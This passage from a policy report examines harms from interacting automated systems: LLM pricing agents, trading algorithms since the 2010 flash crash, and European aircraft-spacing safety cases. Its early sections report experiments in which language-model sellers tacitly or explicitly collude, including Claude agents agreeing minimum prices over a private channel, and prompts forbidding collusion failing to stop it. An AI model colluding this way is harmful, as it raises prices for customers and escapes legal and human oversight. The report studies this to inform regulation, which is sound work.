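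The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, for 300 periods per run. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. One prompt repeated that profit came first, and the sellers using it earned nearly as much as a monopoly would. The other mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and it led to lower prices than the first.

Some of the agents' notes warned against starting a price war. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plan with such a warning. The agent's price rose by about 4 cents on average. A plan to undercut the rival lowered the price by about as much. When they repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was $1.79, still well above $1.47.

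Both sellers in each of those runs used the same model. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) mixed cheap models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek in a market with four sellers, where sellers are more tempted to cut prices. If all four charge the monopoly price of $2.05, each earns $20 per 100 customers, but if one cuts its price to $1.50, it earns $34 and the others earn $8 each. Lee ran each of 11 model combinations 20 times, with 200 periods per run.

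Four copies of Claude gained 79% of the extra profit available from collusion, four copies of Gemini 72%, and four copies of DeepSeek 24%. Four copies of GPT gained none of it, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. Mixing models from different developers did not reliably reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets Lee had combined, and those that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one model from each developer was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

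*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) uses a model to suggest that collusion is harder to sustain when some sellers are less patient than others, because an impatient seller has more to gain from cutting its price now. Such differences may protect customers, but using software from different developers does not guarantee that sellers will differ in patience.

In its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic put three to eight Claude agents into a pricing game. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

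Anthropic counts both versions as collusion. The second is harder to judge, because fierce competition would also drive sellers with identical costs to identical prices, and Anthropic does not say how far above the wholesale price the agents settled. A court would have written messages about price floors as evidence in the first version, but only a record of public prices in the second.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

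Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. California's Cartwright Act of 1907 is similar, as Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains. A seller that only reacts to a rival's price has not agreed to anything. A ban on such reactions would also be hard to design, since a court would have to order the seller to set its price as if it did not know what its rival charged.

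Calvano and colleagues give another reason why the law tolerates tacit collusion, which is that people find it extremely difficult. That reason is weaker if software can do it easily. They suggest that an authority that suspects collusion should demand the sellers' programs and test them in a simulation of their industry, which nobody can do with human managers. The authority could force one program to cut its price and see whether the other punishes it.

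This is an advantage over the arrangements in which a developer or deployer makes the argument, because an authority can demand the programs on both sides. With language models, the authority would also need the exact prompts and notes, and the developer might have retired the model by then. Even if a perfect test showed that the programs punish price cuts and that customers pay more as a result, the authority might still lose the case, because the sellers could reply that they never agreed to anything.

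### RealPage: rivals with the same rent-setting tool

The best-known American dispute over pricing software concerns RealPage, which sells competing landlords software that recommends rents. Federal prosecutors said the software used confidential data from those landlords and let them compete less, ProPublica reported. The government also objected to features that limited rent decreases and to meetings where competing property managers shared sensitive information, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

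The Justice Department and RealPage announced a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, Rico (2025) reported. It must stop using competitors' confidential information to calculate rents, and it may not train its models on data from active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). The terms last seven years, or four if the department decides it no longer needs to supervise the company, Reed Smith notes.

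Renters filed their own class actions in late 2022 and early 2023 against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). Some state claims continue, and a judge in the District of Columbia has cancelled the March 2027 jury trial date there, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

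The renters' settlements show that private lawsuits can make colluding, or even appearing to collude, expensive. But they came nearly four years after the first complaints, and they did not decide whether the landlords had broken the law. The law firm Taft concludes in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that landlords can mostly carry on as before under the federal settlement. Even if RealPage obeyed every restriction on confidential data, landlords' separate pricing agents could still read each other's advertised rents and learn not to undercut them.

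### What California changed

California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, amends the Cartwright Act to cover any "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that has at least two users and draws on competitors' data. That data can be public (Alston & Bird, 2025). The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also creates liability for coercing others to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices, according to Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026).

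AB 325 also makes it easier to begin a lawsuit. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a complaint only has to make a conspiracy plausible and need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. This may help most when the evidence is inside a company's computers, because a plaintiff usually has to get past the first stage of a lawsuit before demanding it. Morgan Lewis thinks federal courts may or may not apply the easier standard. A companion law, SB 763, raises the criminal fines.

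Other places have gone further in one industry or rely on existing law. New York's statute applies to residential rents, while California's covers all markets, as Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith note in *AB 325 and SB 763*. Lawyers at Sheppard Mullin, whose article PYMNTS summarises, think AB 325 may largely repeat the Cartwright Act's existing prohibitions, because a violation still requires a conspiracy or coercion.

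The table applies these rules to three ways in which sellers might end up with high prices.

| Arrangement | Evidence an enforcer might find | Position under AB 325 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals share a tool that uses their data | Contracts, data transfers, product features and meetings | A common algorithm, but the enforcer must still prove an agreement or coercion |
| Separately built agents send each other private messages | Messages that set minimum prices | Probably no common algorithm, though the messages may help prove an ordinary conspiracy |
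| Separately built agents only watch public prices | Prices, and the agents' behaviour in tests | Probably no common algorithm and no agreement |

A shared tool is the easiest case for a regulator to pursue because somebody had to build it, sell it and supply it with rivals' data, and each step leaves records and witnesses. In the last row, each seller bought its own software and lawfully told it to make money.

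The boundary between the rows can also be unclear. Suppose two hardware shops each let Claude read the other's website and then set prices. Claude might count as a common pricing algorithm because it has two users and draws on competitors' data, but a court could decide that the definition was never meant to cover a general-purpose model. If one shop switched to Gemini, there would be little basis for calling the algorithm common, but Lee's experiment suggests that prices might still stay high.

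It is also unclear whom to hold liable. In Lee's mixed markets, the Gemini sellers raised prices first but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers, which charged a few cents less and won more customers. Penalizing the seller that raised its price first would therefore punish the business that gained less from the collusion.

A seller may not know that its agent colludes. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user into a cartel, the answer was no. They also quote a Justice Department official who warned companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The warning is sensible, but a company could study its pricing model carefully, find that it avoids price wars, and keep using it without making an agreement with anyone.

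### Should sellers have to prove their software safe first?

The main argument against such a duty is that most of what pricing software does is lawful and often useful. Shops have always checked their rivals' prices, and a shop that responds by charging less is doing what customers want. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, summarises evidence that rent-setting software can bring rents down faster in a recession. Some economic models suggest that better forecasts encourage cartel members to cheat, because the members know when a price cut would win the most business.

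Approval in advance would also be expensive. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, in which over a third of the vendors had already automated their pricing in 2015. Approving each model once would not be enough, since Fish and colleagues found that a few words in a prompt could change prices substantially. A regulator would have to examine the model, its instructions and the likely rivals together, and repeat the work when any of them changed. A small shop might give up its software and react more slowly to larger competitors, which would not help its customers. Terziev and Gulker (2026) argue in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* that even the present laws go too far, because vague and inconsistent statutes leave businesses unsure what they may do.

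These are good reasons not to require a safety case from every shop. They are weaker for a company that sells pricing agents to thousands of shops, because it could spread the cost of testing across them. The vendor could run its agent against copies of itself and a few common rivals, make one agent cut its price, and report whether the others punish it. A position paper cited in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) goes further and argues for certifying AI agents before they make market decisions.

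Telling the agent not to collude is unlikely to be enough. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, while enforcement from outside the agents did. Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer early profits to later ones, which in theory should make punishment less of a deterrent. Prices barely changed, staying at about $1.69.

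Without some duty of this kind, customers pay for tacit collusion, and no company has to argue that its software will not cause it. At the average price in the GPT-5.2 experiment, a household that bought one item a week would pay about $17 a year more than under competition, which is too little to justify a lawsuit. The household might not even suspect collusion, because two shops in healthy competition also charge nearly the same price.

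## Firms and exchanges each hold a part: trading algorithms since the 2010 flash crash

Unlike a shop that switches on a pricing program, a firm that connects a trading program to a stock exchange must show someone that the program is safe. Since the flash crash of May 6, 2010, regulators in the United States and Europe have required firms to control the orders they send, and exchanges to stop trading when prices move too far. Firms and exchanges therefore share the duty to prevent interaction harm in these markets.

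### Half an hour on May 6, 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees American futures markets and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees share trading, so their staffs investigated together and published their report on September 30, 2010.

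According to the joint report, worries about European debt had already pushed prices down that day. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against further losses. It used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took about 20 minutes. In the company's only previous sale of this size, its methods also took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

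The first buyers included high-speed traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. By 2:41 they were selling what they had bought, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund company's program sell faster.

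The table adds times and prices from a study of the full order data by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company, Waddell & Reed, starts selling |
| 2:41 | The steep fall begins, and the Dow Jones index of shares loses about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes |
| 2:45:28 | CME's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
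| 2:49 | A share in the consulting firm Accenture, at $39.98 three minutes earlier, sells for one cent |
| 2:55 | The E-mini is back at its level before the crash |
| 3:00 | Most share prices have largely recovered |

IFM (2011), a financial education institute, explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause but could not complete a trade. Buyers returned and the E-mini recovered. But the pause did not apply to shares, and some fell furthest after it ended. Certain firms had to quote a price at all times, and some had posted prices as low as a penny that they never expected anyone to accept. When the other buyers withdrew, sellers' programs accepted those prices. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

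### Why testing one program would have missed it

A simplified calculation shows how a cautious program can become dangerous. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, the program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, and each contract it sells changes hands *h* times within a minute. If the volume in one minute is *V*, the volume in the next is 10,000 + 0.09 × *h* × *V*.

| Times each contract changes hands | Volume per minute, once it settles | The program's sales per minute |
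|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,989 | 989 |
| 5 | 18,182 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| 12 | Grows without limit | Grow without limit |

If the fund company had tested its program against a recording of an ordinary day, the program would have sold a steady 900 contracts a minute, because the traders in a recording cannot resell what the program sells them. The high-speed traders could also have passed a test, since selling unwanted contracts quickly is a sensible way to limit losses. As with the two booksellers, the result depended on the product of two numbers, and each firm chose only one of them.

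### The dispute over the cause

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, disputed the importance of the large order. It noted that the order made up less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes, and that the fund company sold more than half its contracts while prices were rising. The second point is good, but the first is weaker than it looks because total sales count the same contract each time it changes hands.

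In 2015 American authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", or placing orders with the intent to cancel them. His orders made up 20 to 29% of all offers to sell E-minis that day, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). He admitted the allegations, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. In the criminal case, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

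But Sarao's program had cancelled its orders by 2:40, about a minute before the steep fall. Aldrich and colleagues found that orders so far from the market price had little or no effect on later prices, and they think the joint report's explanation fits the data better. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that the high-speed traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell, so the crash could have happened without any of those programs malfunctioning.

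Another possible explanation is that arbitrage between exchanges broke down, as Menkveld and Yueshen suggest in a 2019 paper also called *The Flash Crash*. Arbitrage traders normally keep prices in line by buying where something is cheap and selling where it is expensive. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the first stocks whose prices diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash.

These explanations can all be partly true, and a CFTC commissioner concluded there was "no one culprit" (Chilton, 2010, *Crash Cart*). Aldrich and colleagues point out that researchers cannot see the specifications of the programs that were trading or rerun the day. An investigator can therefore know which orders arrived and when, almost to the millisecond, without knowing why the programs sent them.

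### What a broker must certify

In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, often called the market access rule. It applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. Each firm must have controls that reject orders if they exceed its credit or capital limits, look mistaken in price or size, or duplicate earlier orders. It must keep a written description of these controls and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

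This comes close to a safety case, with a named person who answers for the argument and a duty to keep it up to date. The broker does not need the SEC to approve the description before trading, but SEC examiners can ask to see it. The rule remains in force, and in July 2025 the SEC sought comments on extending its requirements, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025).

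The rule's stated purpose is broader than its detailed requirements. Brokers must control their risks so as not to jeopardise other market participants or "the stability of the financial system", as quoted in *Market Access* by FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator. But the required controls all concern the broker's own orders. Waddell & Reed's order could have passed them, since the firm could afford it and meant to place it.

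### Halts and price bands

The exchanges first responded with a trial rule for shares in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes (Gordon, 2010, *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 ‘flash crash’*). A system called "limit up-limit down" later replaced this rule and became permanent in 2019.

Under limit up-limit down, nobody can trade a share outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. The band is normally 5% either way for large companies and wider for many others. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading stops on every American exchange for five minutes. With a 5% band around $39.98, Accenture shares could not have sold for less than about $37.98. A separate rule stops the whole share market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. A fall of 20%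 ends trading for the day. Falls of 7% stopped trading four times in March 2020.

Halts work without anyone knowing which program is at fault, or whether any is. But the 2010 pause may not have caused the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large index fund arrived increasingly late during the crash. Prices recovered just after the reporting system began to label these trades as delayed, and the labels may have restored traders' confidence. The researchers could not tell whether the delays were a cause or a symptom.

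Halts can also interact badly with each other. On August 24, 2015, the price bands triggered nearly 1,300 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares. Traders found it hard to value a fund when they could not trade the shares it held. Each halt followed its rule, but together they made it harder for prices to recover.

### Who keeps the record

In 2012 the SEC required the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a shared record that tracks orders for shares and options across the American markets, from the first instruction to any resulting trade. Regulators can use it to follow one firm's activity across many exchanges, which took months of work in 2010.

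Joint ownership of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) has gone badly. SIFMA, a trade group for securities firms, complains in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* of insular decisions and large cost overruns. On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613, which created the CAT, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The CAT would continue, but the SEC would own and run it in place of 29 exchanges and associations, and Congress would pay for it. Comments are due by January 25, 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

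The record has two weaknesses that matter for interaction harm. It does not include futures, so investigators would have to combine it with CME's data to see the E-mini trades in which the 2010 crash began. The proposal also allows most firms' clocks to be wrong by up to 50 milliseconds, so two firms' clocks could differ by up to 100. Aldrich and colleagues think that finding causes in such fast markets requires data accurate to the millisecond. The error hardly matters over a longer episode, but when two programs trade within 100 milliseconds of each other, investigators may be unable to tell which one reacted to the other.

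### Europe: firms test, venues provide the place

The European Union's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, sets duties for both trading firms and trading venues. Its detailed standards, RTS 6 for firms and RTS 7 for venues, have applied since January 2018. Britain kept both standards when it left the EU. In 2024 the EU amended MiFID II and told its markets authority to write more detailed standards for trading halts.

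Under RTS 6, a firm must test an algorithm before using it, and the tests must show that it will not contribute to disorderly trading. The firm needs limits on price, order size and the number of messages, and a "kill" function that cancels all its orders at once. Its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Every year the firm's risk managers assess its algorithms and controls, internal auditors check the assessment, and senior management approves it.

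Under RTS 7, trading venues have corresponding duties. A venue must require its members to certify that they have tested their algorithms for disorderly trading and to explain how they did so. It must also provide a test environment, either a simulation that resembles the real market, including disorderly conditions, or dummy securities on its own system. The venue must set its own limits on orders and be able to halt trading, and it can cancel a member's orders if the member's system fails.

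RTS 6 goes further than the American rule because it requires a firm to consider how its algorithm behaves when the market is under stress. But the simulation will not include the current programs of the firm's competitors. Competitors have little reason to supply them, since a rival could learn from watching them run.

### Knight Capital: a certificate for the wrong things

Knight Capital was a large American broker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its software caused it to lose more than $460 million. The rule requiring Knight to control its orders had been in force for a year by then.

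The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what went wrong. A technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to exchanges, and nobody checked the eighth. It still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched the old code on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that the old code used to detect when an order was complete. So the eighth server kept sending orders that other parts of Knight's system had already recorded as filled.

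In 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half the trading. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but they were not marked as alerts and nobody acted on them. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made them malfunction too.

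Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they met the rule. Its reviewers mostly listed the controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the order-sending software malfunctioned. Its monitoring tool displayed the growing positions but could not stop orders and did not show the limits. The chief executive's certificate was also defective because he certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied.

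The SEC concluded that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the episode. In its first case under the rule, it fined Knight $12 million, about 2.6% of what the error cost. Knight's strong financial incentive to avoid such an error and its duty under the rule to look for one were not enough, because its review left out the part that failed.

Exchanges cancelled trades in six stocks whose prices had moved at least 30% and let the rest stand. Because of Knight's error, some other traders had overpaid and others had gained.

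### Citigroup: the controls that worked and those that did not

On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a group of shares worth $58 million, but he typed the figure into the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. Later findings by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) show what happened to the order at each control.

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Warning on the trader's screen | Failed: it listed 711 alerts, showed only the first 18 without scrolling, and let him dismiss them all |
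| Automatic blocks | Stopped $255 billion and let $189 billion through |
| Program that spread the sale over the day | Had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled |
| Citigroup's monitoring staff | Failed to escalate the alerts quickly enough |

The automatic blocks stopped a little over half of the order, but the part they let through was still more than 3,000 times the intended amount. Citigroup had no control that would reject the whole order because of its size. The trader noticed his mistake and cancelled the order after about 15 minutes, but Sweden's main share index had already briefly fallen by about 8%. There were fewer buyers than usual because many traders were away for a public holiday in Britain.

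Citigroup lost about $48 million on the trades. In 2024 the FCA fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined it £33.9 million. Germany's regulator added a fine of about €13 million. The regulators only had to show that Citigroup's controls were inadequate, whereas a price-fixing case would have required them to prove an agreement between firms.

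### Does anyone argue for the mix?

This division of duties works best for errors like Knight's and Citigroup's, where one firm made a mistake, its own controls should have caught it, and the regulators knew whom to fine. The 2010 crash was different, at least in the joint report's account, because each firm's program did what its owner intended. If it happened again, price bands would probably limit the fall. But every broker could have a valid certificate, and every European firm an approved assessment, without anyone having considered the combination of programs that caused the crash.

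American rules do not require anyone to argue that this combination is safe. European rules come closer, because they require trading venues to assess their own systems every year and consider how much algorithmic trading they host. But venues only have to assess whether their systems and controls suit their business, not whether their members' algorithms will behave well together.

Such an argument could at least rest on something measurable. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the likelihood of a flash crash depends on the ratio between high-speed traders whose orders use up others' offers and slower investors who trade on what they think a share is worth. No firm can control this ratio or see more than its own part of it. An exchange could estimate it from its order records. A regulator could do so across several exchanges and require wider safety margins when the ratio became dangerous.

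There is a reasonable case against requiring a full safety argument. Firms change their programs so often that an argument could be out of date within days, secrecy would make it expensive to produce, and a trading halt limits the damage even when nobody understands the cause. But only large, fast price moves trigger halts. If trading programs learned to keep the gap between buying and selling prices slightly too wide, as the simulated shops learned to keep prices high, no price band would stop them.

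### What agents on the open internet lack

Exchanges can enforce all this because a trader must go through them. A program reaches an American exchange through a broker, which has a legal duty to check the program's orders, and the exchange can disconnect the broker. By contrast, anyone can launch an AI agent that sends emails, fills in web forms and calls other companies' software, and if one website blocks the agent, it can carry on elsewhere.

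An exchange can also watch a single number, the price. A 5% move in a few minutes is unusual enough to justify a halt whatever the reason, and a five-minute halt does most traders little harm. Choosing what should trigger a halt is harder when agents are negotiating a contract or changing files on a shared server. Stopping them halfway may itself do damage, for instance if one agent has deleted the original files before another has finished copying them. OpenAI can halt its own research jobs within 35 seconds, but nobody can stop every agent involved in a dispute between companies.

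Exchanges can also sometimes undo the harm by cancelling trades at absurd prices. They can do this because they record both sides of every trade and their members have agreed to the rules in advance. For AI agents, separate companies usually hold the records of what each agent did, if anyone keeps them, and a deployer may have no contract with the owner of the agent that caused the loss. A marketplace that admitted only registered agents could introduce many of the same controls, but only for dealings inside it.

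## An authority holds the whole argument: closer aircraft spacing over Europe

Stock exchanges can halt trading, but none has to show that its members' programs are safe in combination. European aviation made that kind of argument in 2001, before aircraft at cruising height began to fly closer together. Aircraft above 29,000 feet had kept 2,000 feet apart vertically because the altimeters of the 1960s were too inaccurate at that height for a smaller gap. On January 24, 2002, controllers in 41 countries cut the distance to 1,000 feet. The change, called Reduced Vertical Separation Minima (RVSM), gave them six more flight levels between 29,000 and 41,000 feet.

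Two aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically depend on each other's altimeters and autopilots, which may come from different makers and belong to different airlines. About 3,000 operators flew some 10,000 aircraft at the heights where this spacing applies, according to the *European Programme for Implementation of Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (RVSM)* (2001) from EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates European air traffic. EUROCONTROL argued that the whole arrangement was safe, so no airline or manufacturer had to.

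### Who wrote the safety case and who accepted it

EUROCONTROL ran the programme, designed the procedures, assessed their safety and built a system to check how accurately aircraft keep their height. It wrote one safety case before the change and another afterwards, then issued a monitoring report each year.

The safety case before the change consisted mainly of an analysis of what could go wrong, an estimate of collision risk, and a safety plan from each participating state. FlightGlobal reported that EUROCONTROL planned to submit it first to its own Safety Regulation Commission, whose members came from most of the participating states. It would then go to EUROCONTROL's Provisional Council, which sets policy, and to a European planning group of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. The council gave its approval in July 2001.

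For a training course, Fowler (2008), in *The Generic Safety Argument*, recast the argument as four claims:

1. The design of the closer spacing is acceptably safe.
2. States, airlines and controllers have implemented it as designed.
3. The switchover will be acceptably safe.
4. EUROCONTROL will continue to demonstrate safety once the new spacing is in use.

"Acceptably safe" meant that the collision risk was within a numerical target, no higher than before the change, and as low as reasonably practicable. The evidence included about four years of experience with the same spacing over the North Atlantic and five years of simulations covering 11 busy parts of European airspace. The fourth claim extends the argument to the period after launch, for which Feakins and colleagues find AI safety cases lacking.

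### How two small errors make a collision

ICAO's target allows at most five fatal accidents per billion flight hours from all vertical errors. Technical errors, meaning inaccuracy in the altimeters and autopilots, may cause at most 2.5 of the five.

Two aircraft on neighbouring levels collide only if one passes directly over the other while their height errors close the gap between them. EUROCONTROL estimated how often aircraft pass over each other and how likely such errors are, and multiplied the two figures.

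A simplified example shows why no manufacturer could do this alone. Suppose maker X's equipment occasionally puts an aircraft 500 feet too high, and maker Y's occasionally puts one 500 feet too low. If an X aircraft flies one level below a Y aircraft, they end up at the same height only when both errors occur at the same time. The table assumes that the errors are independent and that X always flies below Y. It also assumes that one passes directly over the other 0.00809 times per flight hour (about once in 124 hours), which is EUROCONTROL's estimate for 2004.

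| X is 500 feet too high | Y is 500 feet too low | Both at once | Risk per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | 8.1 |

X's equipment is equally good in every row, but in the last row the risk is more than three times the technical limit. Even if X's maker had measured its equipment's errors perfectly, it would not have known which row applied, because it had neither Y's error rate nor the traffic data.

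*The EUR RVSM Safety Monitoring Report 2004* (Izquierdo, 2004) did the calculation with real measurements. In about 63,000 flight hours, ground stations recorded 4,321 times when two aircraft on adjacent levels passed within half a nautical mile of each other. EUROCONTROL used these records and the average size of an aircraft to estimate how often one aircraft passed directly over another. It then combined the height errors of each aircraft type, weighted by the type's share of flights, and calculated a probability of 3.62 in a billion that two aircraft assigned levels 1,000 feet apart were actually at the same height.

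0.00809 × 3.62 × 10⁻⁹ = 2.93 × 10⁻¹¹

This is about 0.03 fatal accidents per billion flight hours, 85 times below the technical limit.

The measurements also show that the gap between two aircraft depends on their types. Airbus A330s were off by an average of 47 feet in one direction and Fokker 70s by about 85 feet in the other. An A330 and a Fokker 70 on neighbouring levels would be either 868 or 1,132 feet apart on average, depending on which was above. Two Fokker 70s with the same error would keep their full 1,000 feet. With AI agents, a shared error can cause the problem, as when Anthropic's copies of Claude overloaded a queue by all making the same choice.

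### Checking, approving and excluding aircraft

A crew cannot see an altimeter error. If the altimeter reads 35,000 feet when the aircraft is at 34,900, the autopilot holds the wrong height and the transponder transmits 35,000 feet to controllers. EUROCONTROL therefore needed measurements that did not rely on the aircraft's own instruments.

It built three new ground stations, in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. Each station used five receivers to work out an aircraft's position from its transponder signals, and then used weather data to calculate the altimeter's error (Parry, 2002, *RVSM in Europe*). For aircraft that rarely flew over a station, staff could carry a portable GPS unit on board. Kelly reported that height monitoring cost €30 million of the programme's €150 million.

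Every approved aircraft needed two independent systems for measuring altitude, an automatic control that held its height to within 65 feet, and an alarm that warned when it left its assigned height. National regulators approved the operators, who then put a "W" in their flight plans so that controllers could check their status. EUROCONTROL depended on those regulators, but in January 2001 it understood from operators that some states still had no approval process.

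Controllers kept civil aircraft without approval out of the airspace, except in zones set aside for the transition to other regions. About 2,000 aircraft, which made 8% of the flights at these heights, had no modification available, so their owners had to fly them lower, use them elsewhere or retire them. Government aircraft, about 1% of flights, could still enter without the equipment, but controllers had to keep them 2,000 feet from other traffic. If turbulence made the closer spacing unsafe, supervisors could coordinate with neighbouring states to suspend it and return to at least 2,000 feet.

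By 2004, 100 of 107 groups of similar aircraft met the height-keeping requirements. EUROCONTROL worked with operators and manufacturers to correct aircraft that did not. The checks became permanent. Under European guidance in the *Annex to ED Decision 2012/019/R* (2012), an operator's monitoring plan should include an independent check on a sample of its fleet. EUROCONTROL's *Guidelines for the Certification and Operation of State Aircraft* (2024) still provide for performance monitoring.

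### Most of the risk came from people

Altimeter errors turned out to pose less risk than pilots misunderstanding instructions, controllers making mistakes, and aircraft leaving their assigned levels for other reasons. EUROCONTROL called the risk from these other causes "operational". The table gives its successive estimates in fatal accidents per billion flight hours.

| Assessment | Technical risk | Operational risk | Total |
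|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case before the change | 0.20 | 0.82 | 1.02 |
| Safety case after the change | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 2003 report | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| 2004 report | 0.03 | 0.78–1.94 | 0.81–1.97 |
| Target | 2.5 | None set separately | 5 |

All the totals were below the target, but the operational estimates were based on little evidence. In 2004 EUROCONTROL collected reports for only four months and received 51, of which 29 were usable. Nine described deviations of 1,000 feet or more, enough to put an aircraft at a level another could be using, though no other aircraft was involved in any of them.

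States also failed to report many errors. Izquierdo calculated that if they reported only one in five, the higher estimate for 2004 would exceed the target. Multiplying that estimate, 1.94, by five gives 9.7, nearly twice the permitted risk. Izquierdo concluded that the airspace was "tolerably safe" on the available information, but that nobody could be highly confident that the real risk was below the target.

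ICAO's planning group accepted that conclusion, with the same reservation, in December 2004. The group also asked EUROCONTROL to collect more data and revise its risk model, according to ICAO's *Report of the Forty-Sixth Meeting of the European Air Navigation Planning Group* (2004). A later safety notice, *Operational Error in European RVSM Airspace*, warned that the estimated collision risk was rising because operational errors kept increasing.

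### Two instructions over Überlingen

On July 1, 2002, five months after the change, two aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One was a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and the other was a DHL cargo Boeing with a crew of two.

Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. When two aircraft get dangerously close, their TCAS units exchange signals and choose opposite manoeuvres, so one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

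1. A Swiss controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend.
2. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.
3. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who did not know what TCAS had advised and repeated his instruction.
4. Both aircraft descended and collided less than a minute after the controller's first call. All 71 people died.

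The controller's plan would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, and the TCAS plan would have worked if both crews had followed it. Each plan relied on an assumption about the other crew's actions, and nobody had made sure that the two assumptions were compatible. The same danger had arisen in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board narrowly missed each other after a controller's mistaken instruction conflicted with TCAS. About 100 people were injured.

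The Überlingen collision shows that a safety case for spacing did not settle how pilots, controllers and software should respond to each other in an emergency. The closer spacing did not cause the collision. The aircraft were at the same level, and although that level, 36,000 feet, was one of the six new ones, two aircraft could equally have met on an old one.

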